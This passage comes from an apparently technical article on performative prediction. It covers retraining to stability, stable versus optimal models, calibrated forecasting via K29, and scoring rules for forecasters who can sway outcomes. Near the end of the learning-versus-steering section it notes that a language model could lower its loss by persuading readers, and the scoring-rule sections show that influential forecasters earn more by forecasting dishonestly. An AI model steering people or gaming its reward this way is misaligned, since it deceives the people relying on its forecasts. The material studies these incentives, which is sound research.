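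They illustrate the bounds with German employment records, imagining a model that assigns job training to people at high risk of long-term unemployment. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had records that differed in at least one feature 14 days later. If those changes were responses to a model, the retrained model's loss on the wider population would, with 95% confidence, exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.3. These responses account for 0.29 of this and sampling error for 0.01. The guarantee is loose, since predicting 50% for everyone gives a loss of 0.69.

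In a second exercise, they simulated giving fully effective training to between 1% and 50% of another group, and the bound grew with the share trained. An agency that helps more people learns less about who would have stayed unemployed without help. But these are upper bounds on the error, which may actually be much smaller. The records also contain no real predictions, so neither exercise measures how people respond to a model.

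### When the model stops changing

A bank will usually stop retraining once successive models are nearly the same. If the last retraining changed the model by Δ, the new model is at most Δk/(1 − k) away from a stable model, where k = εβ/γ. In the coin example, k is 0.2, and after the model moves from 0.24 to 0.248, the remaining distance is 0.002. If k were 0.9, a step of the same size could leave a distance of 0.072.

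Sampling noise also moves the model from round to round. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops statistical inference for repeated risk minimization. According to Rodemann and colleagues, its main result is that the model retrained on large samples is approximately normally distributed around the model that retraining on the whole population would have given. A bank can use this to judge whether a change in its model is larger than noise would explain.

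Models can also stop changing without being stable. This may happen because the steps are tiny, because the penalty is large, as in the video example, or because old data outweigh the new. In the school example, predictions based on all past data settle near 0.5 although no stable model exists. The bank should therefore finish with the usual stability check, which is to refit the model completely, using only data from the current model and the loss the bank cares about. If the model passes, the bank may conclude that no other model in its class would predict much better for its current borrowers as they now behave.

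That conclusion doesn't extend to other borrowers, and a stable model can still have the worst possible performative risk. When ε is above the threshold, retraining from a different starting point might have led to a different stable model. In Merton's bank run, retraining would settle near 2% if it started from a low forecast of failure and near 98% if it started from a high one.

A stable model may still have considerable influence on the outcomes it predicts. The bank can't tell from the stable coin model's data alone that the predictions raise repayment among borrowers with clean records. It can see this in the early rounds, when repayment rose from 70% to 74% as the prediction rose from 50% to 70%. If nothing else changed between those rounds, they are the bank's best evidence of how its predictions affect repayment, and it should keep that data after the model has settled.

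## Minimising loss on the data a model produces

A bank that has retrained until its model is stable may still want to know how much lower its loss could be. In the coin example, it could gain little, since the stable model has a performative risk of 0.1875 and the optimal one 0.1833. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models must be close together when predictions have weak effects. By their Theorem 4.3, every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

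‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_z ε/γ.

Here L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit change in a data point, ε is the sensitivity, and γ is the strong convexity constant.

To see why, let d be the distance between the two models. Because the loss is strongly convex, the optimal model's loss on the data that the stable model produces is at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's. Deploying the optimal model instead shifts the data by at most εd, which lowers its loss by at most L_zεd. Its performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so γd²/2 can't exceed L_zεd. Dividing by γd/2 gives the bound.

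For the coin, γ is 2 and ε is 0.2. Flipping an outcome changes the squared loss by at most 1, so L_z is 1 and the bound is 0.2. The optimal θ must therefore lie between 0.05 and 0.45, and its actual value is 0.333. The same steps limit the difference in performative risk to L_zεd, which is at most 0.04 here. The actual difference is 0.0042.

But if L_z or ε is large, 2L_zε/γ can exceed the distance to the furthest model the bank could choose, in which case the bound doesn't rule out any model.

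### A stable model with the highest possible risk

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst available model. The model is a number θ between −1 and 1, and deploying it makes the outcome z = εθ. The loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Let γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75.

One can think of θ as the number of units a trader buys. Her purchase raises the price by z, which earns her θz, and holding the units costs her θ²/2. A loss of −0.25 is then a profit of 0.25. If she buys one unit, the price rises by 0.75 and she makes 0.25. She calculates that she would have made 0.281 by buying 0.75 units, assuming the price had still risen by 0.75. But when she buys 0.75 units in the next round, the price rises by only 0.5625 and she makes 0.141.

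| Model deployed | Outcome z | Loss | Loss she expects after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.281 |
| θ = 0.75 | 0.5625 | −0.141 | −0.158 |
| θ = 0.5625 | 0.422 | −0.079 | −0.089 |
| θ = 0.422 | 0.316 | −0.044 | −0.050 |

Each refit multiplies θ by 0.75, so retraining converges to 0, where she makes nothing. The performative risk is −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at 1 and −1. Every refit lowers the loss on the current data but raises the loss on the data the model produces once deployed.

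L_z is 1 in this example, so the distance bound is 1.5, although no available model is more than 1 away from the stable one. If θ could range from −10 to 10, the stable model's risk would exceed the optimal model's by 25. The gap grows without limit as the range widens.

Half the squared error, (z − θ)²/2, differs from the trader's loss only by the term z²/2, which doesn't involve θ, so retraining goes through exactly the same models under both losses. But under this squared-error loss the performative risk is about 0.031θ², which is lowest at 0, so the worst model for the trader is the best one for a forecaster. Miller and colleagues note that adding any term that depends only on the data to the loss can move the optimum but doesn't change the stable models.

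### When downhill search finds the optimum

A deployer who wants the optimal model can try to reduce performative risk directly by making small changes to the model and keeping those that help. This is sure to work only if performative risk is convex, since otherwise the search may stop at a model that is better than similar models but not the best overall. Miller and colleagues showed that performative risk is convex if a condition they call mixture dominance holds and ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold below which retraining converges.

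Mixture dominance compares the data produced by deploying a model halfway between two others with the data produced by tossing a coin to choose one of the two. The condition requires that any fixed third model have no higher average loss on the halfway model's data than on the coin-toss data, and likewise for compromises other than halfway. It always holds in the credit example, because repayment rates are linear in θ and so the two kinds of data are the same. It fails for the school that tutors everyone once the predicted dropout rate reaches one half. Predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 lead to dropout rates of 1 and 0, which average one half, but a prediction of 0.5 leads to a rate of 0. A model that predicts 1 therefore has a loss of 1 on the halfway data and only 0.5 on the coin-toss data.

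The factor of 2 in the threshold arises because θ appears twice in performative risk, as the model deployed and as the model scored. The curvature of the risk has three sources:

- changing the scored model contributes at least γ;
- changing the deployed model contributes at least 0, by mixture dominance;
- the interaction between the two counts twice and subtracts at most εβ each time.

The total curvature is at least γ − 2εβ. For the credit example this is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, which equals the curvature of 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ². For the trader it is −0.5, so her risk is concave. Her ε of 0.75 is below the threshold of 1, so retraining converges, but it is above the threshold of 0.5, so retraining converges to the point where her risk is highest.

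Performative risk can stay convex above the threshold if the data form a location-scale family, meaning that deploying a model shifts or stretches one fixed distribution by amounts linear in θ. The simulated loan applicants who shift their features by −εθ are an example. If the loss also curves upwards as the data change, moving the data adds curvature that can outweigh the interaction. For the loss (z − θ)²/2 and an outcome with average εθ, the total curvature is 1 − 2ε + ε² = (1 − ε)², which is never negative. The trader's outcome also shifts linearly with θ, but her loss is linear in z, so moving the data adds no curvature.

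Convexity makes the optimal model easier to find, but that model can still be far from the stable one. Suppose outcomes average 10 whatever the model predicts, their standard deviation equals the prediction, and the loss is half the squared error. The stable model predicts 10, which matches the average outcome, and has an expected loss of 50. The optimal model predicts 5, which is 5 below the average outcome, but its expected loss is only 25 because the outcomes are much less scattered.

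### Trial deployments

The simplest way to search is to deploy slightly different models and compare their losses. If the bank tries θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.3, it will find average losses of 0.194 and 0.184. The slope between them is −0.1, so it should raise θ. Researchers call this derivative-free optimization. The bank needs only the loss of each model it deploys, with no theory of how borrowers respond. However, the averages are noisy, and the bank needs nearly 4,000 borrowers per model for the difference of 0.01 to be twice its standard error.

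A gradient method replaces some of these trials with a calculation. The slope of the performative risk is

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)],

where p_θ is the probability density of the data that θ produces. The first term is the effect of changing the predictions while the data stay the same. The second is the effect of changing the data, and retraining leaves it out. At the stable credit model the first term is zero, so the whole slope of −0.1 comes from the second. To calculate it, the bank needs a formula for p_θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one proposal, by Izzo, Ying and Zou, which treats the data as a mixture of bell curves whose centres move with the model. If the formula has the centres moving the wrong way, each step can raise the loss.

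Both methods search locally, so they can get stuck when performative risk isn't convex. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner therefore adapted methods for "bandit" problems, in which a gambler must find the best slot machine by playing. A bank learns more from each trial than a gambler does because it sees the borrowers' data as well as its own loss, and can score any other model on those data. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, an untried model's performative risk differs from that score by at most L_zε times its distance from the deployed model.

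Suppose the bank has deployed only θ = 0.25. On the resulting data, θ = −0.5 has a loss of 0.75. Deploying that model could lower its loss by at most 0.15, to 0.6, so the bank can discard it without trying it. This one deployment rules out every model outside the range from 0.05 to 0.45, which is also the range the distance bound gives. But the bank has to know ε. If it assumed 0.05 when the true value was 0.2, it would keep only the models between 0.2 and 0.3 and discard the optimum.

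Even this method is slow when the model has many parameters. In the worst case, the average excess loss over T deployments shrinks like T^(−1/(d+2)), where d can be as large as the number of parameters. With ten parameters, d can be 10, and halving the average excess loss then takes about 4,000 times as many deployments.

### Estimating the response first

Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that needs far less data if the bank knows the form of the response. In the first stage, the bank deploys randomly chosen models, records the data, and fits a line to estimate how the data shift with θ. It also deploys the model θ = 0 to see the data without that shift. In the second stage, it simulates the response to every other model and chooses the one with the lowest simulated loss.

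In the credit example, the bank can work out the response for borrowers with clean records, 0.7 + 0.2θ, from its first two rounds of retraining. It can then calculate the optimal θ, which is 1/3, without more trials.

For location families, the two-stage method needs on the order of d/Δ samples to get within Δ of the lowest risk, where d is the number of parameters, compared with d²/Δ² for derivative-free search. With ten parameters and a target of 0.01, that is about a thousand samples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. In Miller and colleagues' tests on the credit-scoring simulator, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples when responses were weak, while derivative-free search had not fully converged after a million. When responses were very strong, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, and they could not get useful accuracy from derivative-free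 search. But the simulated applicants respond linearly by construction, so the two-stage method already assumed the correct form of response.

A bank may assume the wrong form for how repayment depends on θ. Suppose repayment stops rising once it reaches 74%. The first two rounds produce the same data as if it kept rising, so the bank still deploys θ = 1/3. It expects 76.7% of borrowers with clean records to repay and a loss of 0.1833, but 74% repay and the loss is 0.201, which is worse than the 0.194 it had at θ = 0.2. The bank will notice the error only after it has lent on those terms.

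Kehrenberg and colleagues separate two errors in an estimated map. Statistical error comes from having too few observations, and it shrinks as the bank collects more. Misspecification error comes from assuming the wrong form, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. Lin and Zrnic showed that a slightly wrong map can still be the better choice when data are scarce, because methods that assume no form learn slowly. Xue and Sun instead consider every map within a set distance of the estimate and choose the model with the lowest worst-case risk.

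The problem is easier under outcome performativity, where a prediction changes only the outcome of the person it is about. Kim and Perdomo showed how to learn a single predictor, which they call a performative omnipredictor, that can be used to minimise many different losses. It estimates the chance of each outcome for each kind of person under each prediction she might receive. Suppose a certain kind of student has a 50% chance of graduating if the school predicts that she will graduate, and an 80% chance if it predicts that she won't and gives her extra help. The school can use these two estimates to choose a prediction for different goals. If it wants as few wrong predictions as possible, it should predict that she will graduate, since that is wrong 50% of the time and the other prediction is wrong 80% of the time. If it wants her to graduate, it should predict that she won't, so that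 she gets the extra help.

For simple sets of losses and decision rules, Kim and Perdomo proved that a simple omnipredictor is enough, even if the true response is too complicated for it to describe in full. But the school must have made both predictions about similar students. If its old model always predicted that students like her would graduate, its records contain the 50% but not the 80%. Kim and Perdomo therefore require data from a period when the school partly randomized its predictions, so that chance partly decided who got help.

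Little is known about how well any of these methods would work on real people. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models, and they point out that collecting one could be very expensive or unethical.

### Learning and steering

A bank can lower its performative risk by predicting its borrowers better or by changing them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two by choosing a baseline model φ and writing the performative risk of θ as

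PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [PR(θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

The first term is the loss of θ on the baseline data, and lowering it is learning. The bracketed term is the change in that loss when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ), and lowering it is steering, which they describe as moving to "a new distribution that suits us better". In the credit example, let the baseline be θ = 0, at which the bank predicted 50% for everyone.

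| Model | Loss on baseline data | Change from steering | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effect, θ = 0.2 | 0.21 | −0.016 | 0.194 |
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 0.2125 | −0.025 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.333 | 0.2278 | −0.0444 | 0.1833 |

The model with the lowest performative risk performs worst of the three on the baseline data, so its whole advantage comes from steering. Steering also lowered the stable model's risk, although the analysts who retrained it were only trying to fit their data.

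The amounts attributed to learning and steering depend on the baseline. Starting from the stable model, moving to the optimal one raises loss by 0.0069 through learning and lowers it by 0.0111 through steering. A claim about how much a model steers is therefore incomplete without a baseline. Field data are needed to determine how far a company can steer people in practice.

The loss determines which data suit the deployer. The trader wanted a bigger price movement, but under squared loss the deployer does best when people are predictable. A school that predicts how many hours its pupils will study can illustrate an extreme case from Miller and colleagues. Suppose the hours each pupil studies have a mean and standard deviation both equal to the school's prediction. Every forecast is then right on average, and every model is stable. The only optimal model predicts zero hours for everyone, because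 then nobody studies and the error is zero.

### Whether to aim for the optimum

The argument for optimality is that performative risk is the loss a deployer will incur, and a stable model may have the highest performative risk of any model. Optimality also lets the deployer take outcomes into account. Miller and colleagues suggest that a lender who wants fewer defaults add a penalty to the loss when the average default rate is too high. Retraining ignores this penalty because the penalty depends only on the data, but a deployer who minimises performative risk will respond to it. Under their conditions for location-scale families, a convex penalty keeps the performative risk convex.

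The argument against minimising this loss is that most losses leave out what the people affected care about. The optimal credit model could therefore make borrowers with poor records default more often, and the school that minimises wrong predictions withholds help that would have raised a student's chance of graduation from 50% to 80%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also report that when people change their features to get a better prediction, the optimal rule maximises social burden under a broad range of assumptions about behaviour. Social burden is the cost that qualified people must bear to be classified as qualified.

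Minimizing a purely predictive loss over everything the model can influence is therefore a bad objective when the outcomes matter to the people predicted. A bank or a school can often fix this by including the outcome in the objective, since most people agree that repaying a loan and graduating are good, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give those outcomes.

A language model that predicts what people would endorse after reflection is harder to fix in this way, because a developer who penalized undesirable judgements would be deciding what people should conclude. The developer could instead minimize only the learning term by scoring predictions against judgements that people reached without the model's briefing. The model would lose some accuracy about people who do read the briefing, but it could no longer lower its loss by persuading them.

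## Calibrated predictions that explain nothing

A deployer may want only that its predictions be right about the outcomes that follow them, without trying to steer anyone. Perdomo proved that this is always possible, even when people respond abruptly, and that it often takes no more data than it would if predictions had no effect. But he also found that such predictions can have almost the highest possible performative risk.

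### Multicalibration and indistinguishability

The requirement he uses is stricter than ordinary calibration. A credit model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated overall and also within each group on a list, such as the young or the self-employed. Formally, a predictor is performatively multicalibrated to within ε if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in a collection C.

Here p is the prediction for a person with features x, and y is her outcome after she receives it. Each test c is a rule for weighting the errors y − p before averaging them. If c is always 1, the test compares the average prediction with the average outcome, and Simon's proof guaranteed only that these two match. If c is 1 for self-employed borrowers with a predicted risk of 20% and 0 for everyone else, the test checks only that group. The outcomes have to come from after deployment, because a model that was calibrated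 before a hospital adopted it may not be calibrated afterwards.

Small groups get weaker protection. Suppose 10% of borrowers are self-employed and have a predicted risk of 20%, but 30% of them default. The average in the formula is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so a bank that tolerates ε = 0.01 will accept the model despite an error of ten percentage points in this group.

Outcome indistinguishability is an equivalent requirement for yes-or-no outcomes. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024), in *From Fairness to Infinity*, describe it as a comparison between the natural world and a simulated one. The simulated records contain the same people and predictions, but each outcome ỹ comes from tossing a coin that gives 1 with probability p. A distinguisher A is a rule that looks at one record and outputs 1 or 0. The predictor passes if, for every distinguisher in a chosen collection,

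E[A(x, p, y)] = E[A(x, p, ỹ)].

The two kinds of record differ only in their outcomes, so A can distinguish them only if its output depends on the outcome. The difference between A's average outputs on the two kinds is therefore the multicalibration test with c(x, p) = A(x, p, 1) − A(x, p, 0).

The bank that charged its borrowers more, and so doubled their risk to the predicted 20%, passes this comparison. Its records look just like tosses of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Perdomo warns that anyone who saw only such records might think the predictor was very good and had no influence on the outcomes.

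### Forecasting by correcting past errors

Perdomo's method starts from *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), in which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer treated forecasting as a game where an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. They proved that a forecaster can pass any continuous test, whatever the opponent does. Borrowers who respond to their predictions can't make forecasting harder than an opponent who is trying to make the forecaster fail, so the result also covers them, without any assumption about how smoothly they respond.

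The algorithm is called K29. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes this kind of method as accounting, because the forecaster picks each forecast to offset earlier errors and doesn't try to work out what will happen. In the simplest version, the average forecast only has to match the average outcome. The forecaster keeps a running total of the errors y − p, predicts 1 if the total is zero or more, and predicts 0 otherwise. After the first round, each forecast repeats the previous outcome.

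Suppose the school that tutors whenever the predicted dropout rate is at least one half now predicts and tutors one student at a time. The simplest version of K29 predicts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and is completely wrong every time. But the average forecast and the dropout rate are both one half, so the forecasts are calibrated on average.

A second test, c = p, rules this out. The school now keeps two totals: A, the sum of the errors, and B, the sum of each error times its forecast. It combines them into S(p) = A + Bp and chooses the next forecast as follows.

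1. If S(1) is zero or more, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, S changes sign between 0 and 1, so find the p at which S(p) = 0 by repeatedly halving the interval.
4. Observe the outcome and update A and B.

The school's first nine forecasts are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.22, 0.62 and 0.27.

To see why the errors stay small, let e = y − p be the error of the latest forecast. Updating the totals changes A² + B² by

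2e·S(p) + e²(1 + p²).

The first term is never positive. In step 3, S(p) is zero. In step 1, S is zero or more and the forecast is 1, so e can't be positive. Step 2 is the same with the signs reversed. The second term is at most 2. After T forecasts, A² + B² is therefore at most 2T, and the average error on either test is at most √(2/T). For 10,000 students, that bound is 0.014.

The full algorithm handles many tests at once, including tests that depend on a person's features. It follows the same steps with

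S(p) = Σ k((x, p), (xᵢ, pᵢ))(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over all past cases. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar the present case would be to each past case if the forecast were p. A positive sum means that forecasts like p for people like this one have been too low. In the school's version, k is 1 + p·pᵢ. For any finite list of tests, one can take k to be the sum of c(x, p)·c(xᵢ, pᵢ) over the list.

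K29 also gives sensible forecasts when nobody is responding to them. On 1,000 simulated fair coin tosses, Vovk and colleagues found its forecasts almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which follows the share of heads so far. When they added 1,000 tails in a row, K29 lowered its forecast probability of heads fairly quickly.

### From past forecasts to a predictor

K29 produces a new prediction rule each round. After n rounds, Perdomo keeps all n rules. To predict for a new person, the deployer picks one of them at random.

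This works under outcome performativity, where a prediction can affect the outcome of the person it is about but not features or other people. The data from the random mixture are therefore an equal blend of the data that the n rules would produce separately. The mixture's expected error on any test is the average of the rules' expected errors, which is close to K29's average error during training.

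For a finite list of continuous tests with values between −1 and 1, the mixture's error on every test is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√(|C|/n) + 4√((ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/n),

where |C| is the number of tests. The first term bounds K29's own error during training, and the second allows for chance. With ten tests, 95% confidence and 100,000 borrowers, the limit is about 0.039, and four times as many borrowers would halve it. Error falls at the same rate, 1/√n, when one estimates a simple average in a population that doesn't react.

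This count includes people and computing time, but not the time spent waiting for outcomes. K29 needs each outcome before it can make the next forecast. That may suit a video platform, which learns within seconds whether someone clicked. A bank that makes one-year loans would have to wait a year between forecasts, so following the procedure exactly would take 100,000 years.

The other limitation is that the tests must be continuous in the forecast, although people's responses need not be. In the school example, a student with a forecast below 50% always drops out, and a student with a higher forecast never does. The errors therefore push the forecasts towards 50% from both sides. After 10,000 students, the forecasts' average distance from 50% is at most about 3 percentage points. An auditor who groups all forecasts of roughly 50% will find that about half of those students dropped out. But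 if she separates forecasts of 49.9% from those of 50%, every student in the first group will have dropped out and every student in the second will have stayed.

Vovk and colleagues discuss the same pattern of outcomes, which the statistician Philip Dawid had used to prove that no forecasting method is calibrated on every possible sequence. They point out that someone who can measure the forecasts only to finite precision won't detect the failure. Dwork and colleagues remove the continuity requirement by having the forecaster choose at random between nearby forecasts. This helps if the outcome depends only on the probabilities she uses to choose, but it doesn't help the school, because students respond to the forecast she draws.

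### Why calibrated predictors are stable

Suppose a deployer has a predictor that passes these tests and considers replacing it with a rival model h. On any one record, the rival's extra squared loss is

(y − h)² − (y − p)² = (p − h)² + 2(p − h)(y − p).

The first term on the right can't be negative. In the second, p − h is the difference between p − 1/2 and h − 1/2. If the predictor passes the tests c = p − 1/2 and c = h − 1/2 to within ε, the average of the second term is at most 4ε in size. The rival can therefore be better by at most 4ε on the data that the current predictor produces. If this holds for every h in a class of models, the predictor is performatively stable with respect to that class, to within 4ε. (Perdomo's Theorem 4.2 gives 2ε because he uses half the squared loss.)

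Repeated retraining was guaranteed to converge only if the data changed smoothly, and not too fast, as the model changed. Perdomo assumes neither condition, but requires that predictions affect only outcomes and that the outcomes are yes or no. His predictor is randomized, so it is a stable mixture of the kind described earlier rather than a single stable model.

The method leads to stability rather than optimality because it checks predictions only against the outcomes that follow them. Finding the optimum requires something like Kim and Perdomo's omnipredictor, which also predicts what would have happened if a person had received a different prediction. Such a model is harder to learn, and Kim and Perdomo found that the complexity of directly extending multicalibration to it grows exponentially with the number of possible predictions.

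### A calibrated forecast with a loss of 0.25

Perdomo's negative result, Theorem 5.1, uses an example with no features and a single yes-or-no event. The response function is

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and g(p) = p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

The event's probability, g, always differs from the forecast by one percentage point, in the direction of one half. No fixed forecast is correct, because g jumps from above the diagonal to below it at 0.5.

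A forecaster can instead toss a fair coin to choose between 50% and 50.1%. After a forecast of 50% the event has a 51% chance, and after a forecast of 50.1% it has a 49.1% chance. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%. More generally, if the two forecasts are 1/2 and 1/2 + α, the error on a test c is

0.005 × (c(1/2) − c(1/2 + α)).

For any continuous test, this error approaches zero as α shrinks. If c changes by at most 10 per unit change in the forecast, the error at α = 0.001 is at most 0.00005. But one has to choose the test before α, because for any given α, a steep enough test will still give an error of 0.01. An auditor who kept the 50% and 50.1% forecasts apart would need about 5,500 outcomes of each for the gap between their frequencies to be twice its standard error.

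The mixture's average squared loss is almost exactly 0.25, the same as the variance of the outcome, so the forecasts are as uninformative as predicting 50% for every coin toss. If the forecaster had always predicted 0, the event would have happened 1% of the time and the loss would have been 0.01. Always predicting 1 would have given the same loss. Perdomo says the performative risk peaks at one half. The exact peak is 0.2501, at 0.49 and 0.51, but this doesn't affect his argument.

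In this example, good calibration forces the forecaster towards the worst forecasts. The average of (p − 1/2)(y − p) is −0.01 times the average distance of the forecasts from one half, so passing the test c = p − 1/2 exactly would require every forecast to equal one half, which gives a loss of 0.25. A forecast of 0 is miscalibrated by only one percentage point, so a deployer who tolerated that error could cut the loss to 0.01.

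Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them accurately. That follows if the aim is a low squared loss, and he explicitly sets aside the question of which loss to use. But a constant forecast of 0 explains none of the variation in outcomes either. Its loss is 0.01, slightly more than the 0.0099 variance of the outcomes it leads to. Its loss is lower only because those outcomes hardly vary. Making the event this rare is an improvement if the event is a default, but not if it is a graduation.

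### When every prediction comes true

If the gap of 0.01 shrinks to zero, the response function becomes g(p) = p, so whatever chance the forecaster announces becomes the true chance. This limiting case is an original illustration, not an example from Perdomo's paper.

| Forecast | Event occurs in Perdomo's example | Loss | Event occurs if g(p) = p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |
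| 25% | 26% | 0.1925 | 25% | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.1925 | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |

The average error after any forecast p is now zero, so every forecast is calibrated and passes every test, including the abrupt ones that the school failed. The same is true of a model that uses people's features in an absurd way. If a bank predicted a 10% default rate on one side of a street and a 40% rate on the other, exactly those shares would default. Calibration gives no reason to prefer this model to one that predicts 25% for everyone, or to one that swaps the two rates.

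Stability doesn't help either, because every model is stable. A bank that retrained would get its current model back each time, so it couldn't measure the feedback by comparing successive retrainings.

Squared loss does distinguish between forecasts, but on a poor basis. It equals p(1 − p), so a bank that minimized it would predict either certain repayment or certain default for each borrower. The bank would have no reason to prefer either prediction, even though whether the borrower repays depends entirely on which one it makes.

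Real response functions are unlikely to be exactly g(p) = p, but a bank may not notice how close its borrowers' response function is to this. If the bank only ever predicts a 20% chance of default for a certain kind of borrower, and 20% of them default, its records don't show whether any other prediction would also have come true or whether predictions have no effect.

### Who can rely on a calibrated forecast

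A calibrated forecast is still useful to people who take the outcomes as given. Suppose an investor buys loans after the bank has set their interest rates. If the bank's model is calibrated on such loans, she can rely on a predicted 20% chance of default when pricing them. It doesn't matter to her whether higher interest rates caused some of the defaults, as long as future borrowers respond to the bank's predictions as past ones did.

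Perdomo and Recht prove a general version of this for forecasters who use methods like K29. If a decision maker treats each forecast as the true probability and chooses the best action for it, her total loss will be almost as low as if she had known all the outcomes in advance but had to take the same action every time. If the outcome never changes the loss from an action by more than 1, her average loss over 10,000 decisions will be at most 0.028 higher. The forecaster has to design the tests for the decision maker's loss, and the effect of the outcome on that loss has to vary continuously with the forecast. The comparison holds the outcomes fixed, so it does not show whether different forecasts would have led to better outcomes.

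Even for the investor, a good record on a test may mean little. Perdomo and Recht give an extreme example, in which the forecaster has to name a value that the outcome will stay below 90% of the time. She can meet this target almost exactly, without looking at any outcomes, by naming the highest possible value nine times out of ten and the lowest possible value the tenth time.

A calibration record can't show whether a borrower would have defaulted at the ordinary rate, because that depends on what would have happened without the prediction. Similarly, suppose a language model writes a briefing on a policy and predicts an 80% chance that each reader will endorse the policy after reading it, and 80% of them do. A campaign that plans to send the same briefing to similar people can rely on that figure, but the share who would have endorsed the policy after reading someone else's briefing may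 be very different.

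## Scoring a forecaster who can influence the outcome

So far, a training procedure has chosen the predictions. A newspaper could instead hire an expert to forecast whether a bank will suffer a run, and pay her according to her accuracy. If she understands how depositors will react to her forecast, she can work out which forecast will earn her the most.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule sets the payment, or score, S(p, y) for a forecast p when the outcome is y. Higher scores are better, so a score is like a loss with its sign reversed. Suppose an expert believes an event has probability q, and her forecast can't affect whether it happens. The rule is proper if no forecast gives her a higher expected score than q does, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives her a lower one.

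The quadratic and logarithmic rules are both strictly proper. The quadratic rule gives a score of 1 − 2(y − p)², so maximizing the score is the same as minimizing squared loss. A forecast of 70% scores 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Developers pretrain language models to predict the next piece of text by minimizing the negative of this score, known as cross-entropy loss.

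If an event has probability q, an honest forecaster's expected score under the quadratic rule is V(q) = q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a certainty. If she can influence the event, she may therefore score higher by pushing q towards 0 or 1.

### A forecast of a bank run

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast honest if it equals the probability the expert gives the event once she has published the forecast. If g(p) is her probability after publishing the forecast p, an honest forecast is a fixed point of g, with g(p) = p.

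In their bank-run example, the response function is

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

There are three honest forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, they and two dishonest ones have these expected scores:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
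| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Among the honest forecasts, those closer to certainty get a higher expected score, and the score is the same whether the bank will probably fail or probably survive. But the expert gets her highest expected score by forecasting a 100% chance of failure, which makes a run 94.6% likely. Under the logarithmic rule she would avoid 100%, because the penalty is infinite if the bank survives. Her best forecast would be about 97%, and the chance of a run would then be about 94%.

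### Why honesty almost never pays best

For any proper rule with a smooth V, the expected score of publishing p is V(p) + V′(p)(g(p) − p), where V′ is the slope of V. If the expert raises her forecast slightly, her expected score changes at the rate

V″(p)(g(p) − p) + V′(p)g′(p).

The term with g(p) − p rewards accuracy, and the term with g′(p) rewards influence. At an honest forecast the accuracy term is zero, so an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the influence term is also zero. This happens only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event or V is flat at that point. Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, V is flat only at 50%.

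Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth and varied family, the probability that the highest-scoring forecast is honest is zero. Changing the scoring rule doesn't help in general. For every strictly proper rule and every forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function for which that forecast is the only fixed point, and so the only honest forecast, but some dishonest forecast scores higher.

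Setting the rate above to zero gives the error of the best forecast:

p − g(p) = g′(p)V′(p)/V″(p).

For the quadratic rule, the right-hand side is g′(p)(p − 1/2). The optimal coin model overstated repayment by 6.7 percentage points because its forecast was 33.3 points from one half and the response had a slope of 0.2. With that slope, the error cannot exceed 10 points under the quadratic rule or about 4.5 points under the logarithmic rule.

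Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes under the quadratic rule. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them within the time limit. The average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases it was above 0.138, or about 10 points. These errors would be large enough to mislead a decision maker, but they depend on how the response functions were generated and on the assumption that the forecaster knows her influence exactly.

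### Scoring rules designed for influence

The error formula suggests choosing a rule for which V′/V″ is small everywhere. This is possible with two outcomes: if V(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K. With K = 100 and a response slope of at most 1, the best forecast is then within one percentage point of the truth.

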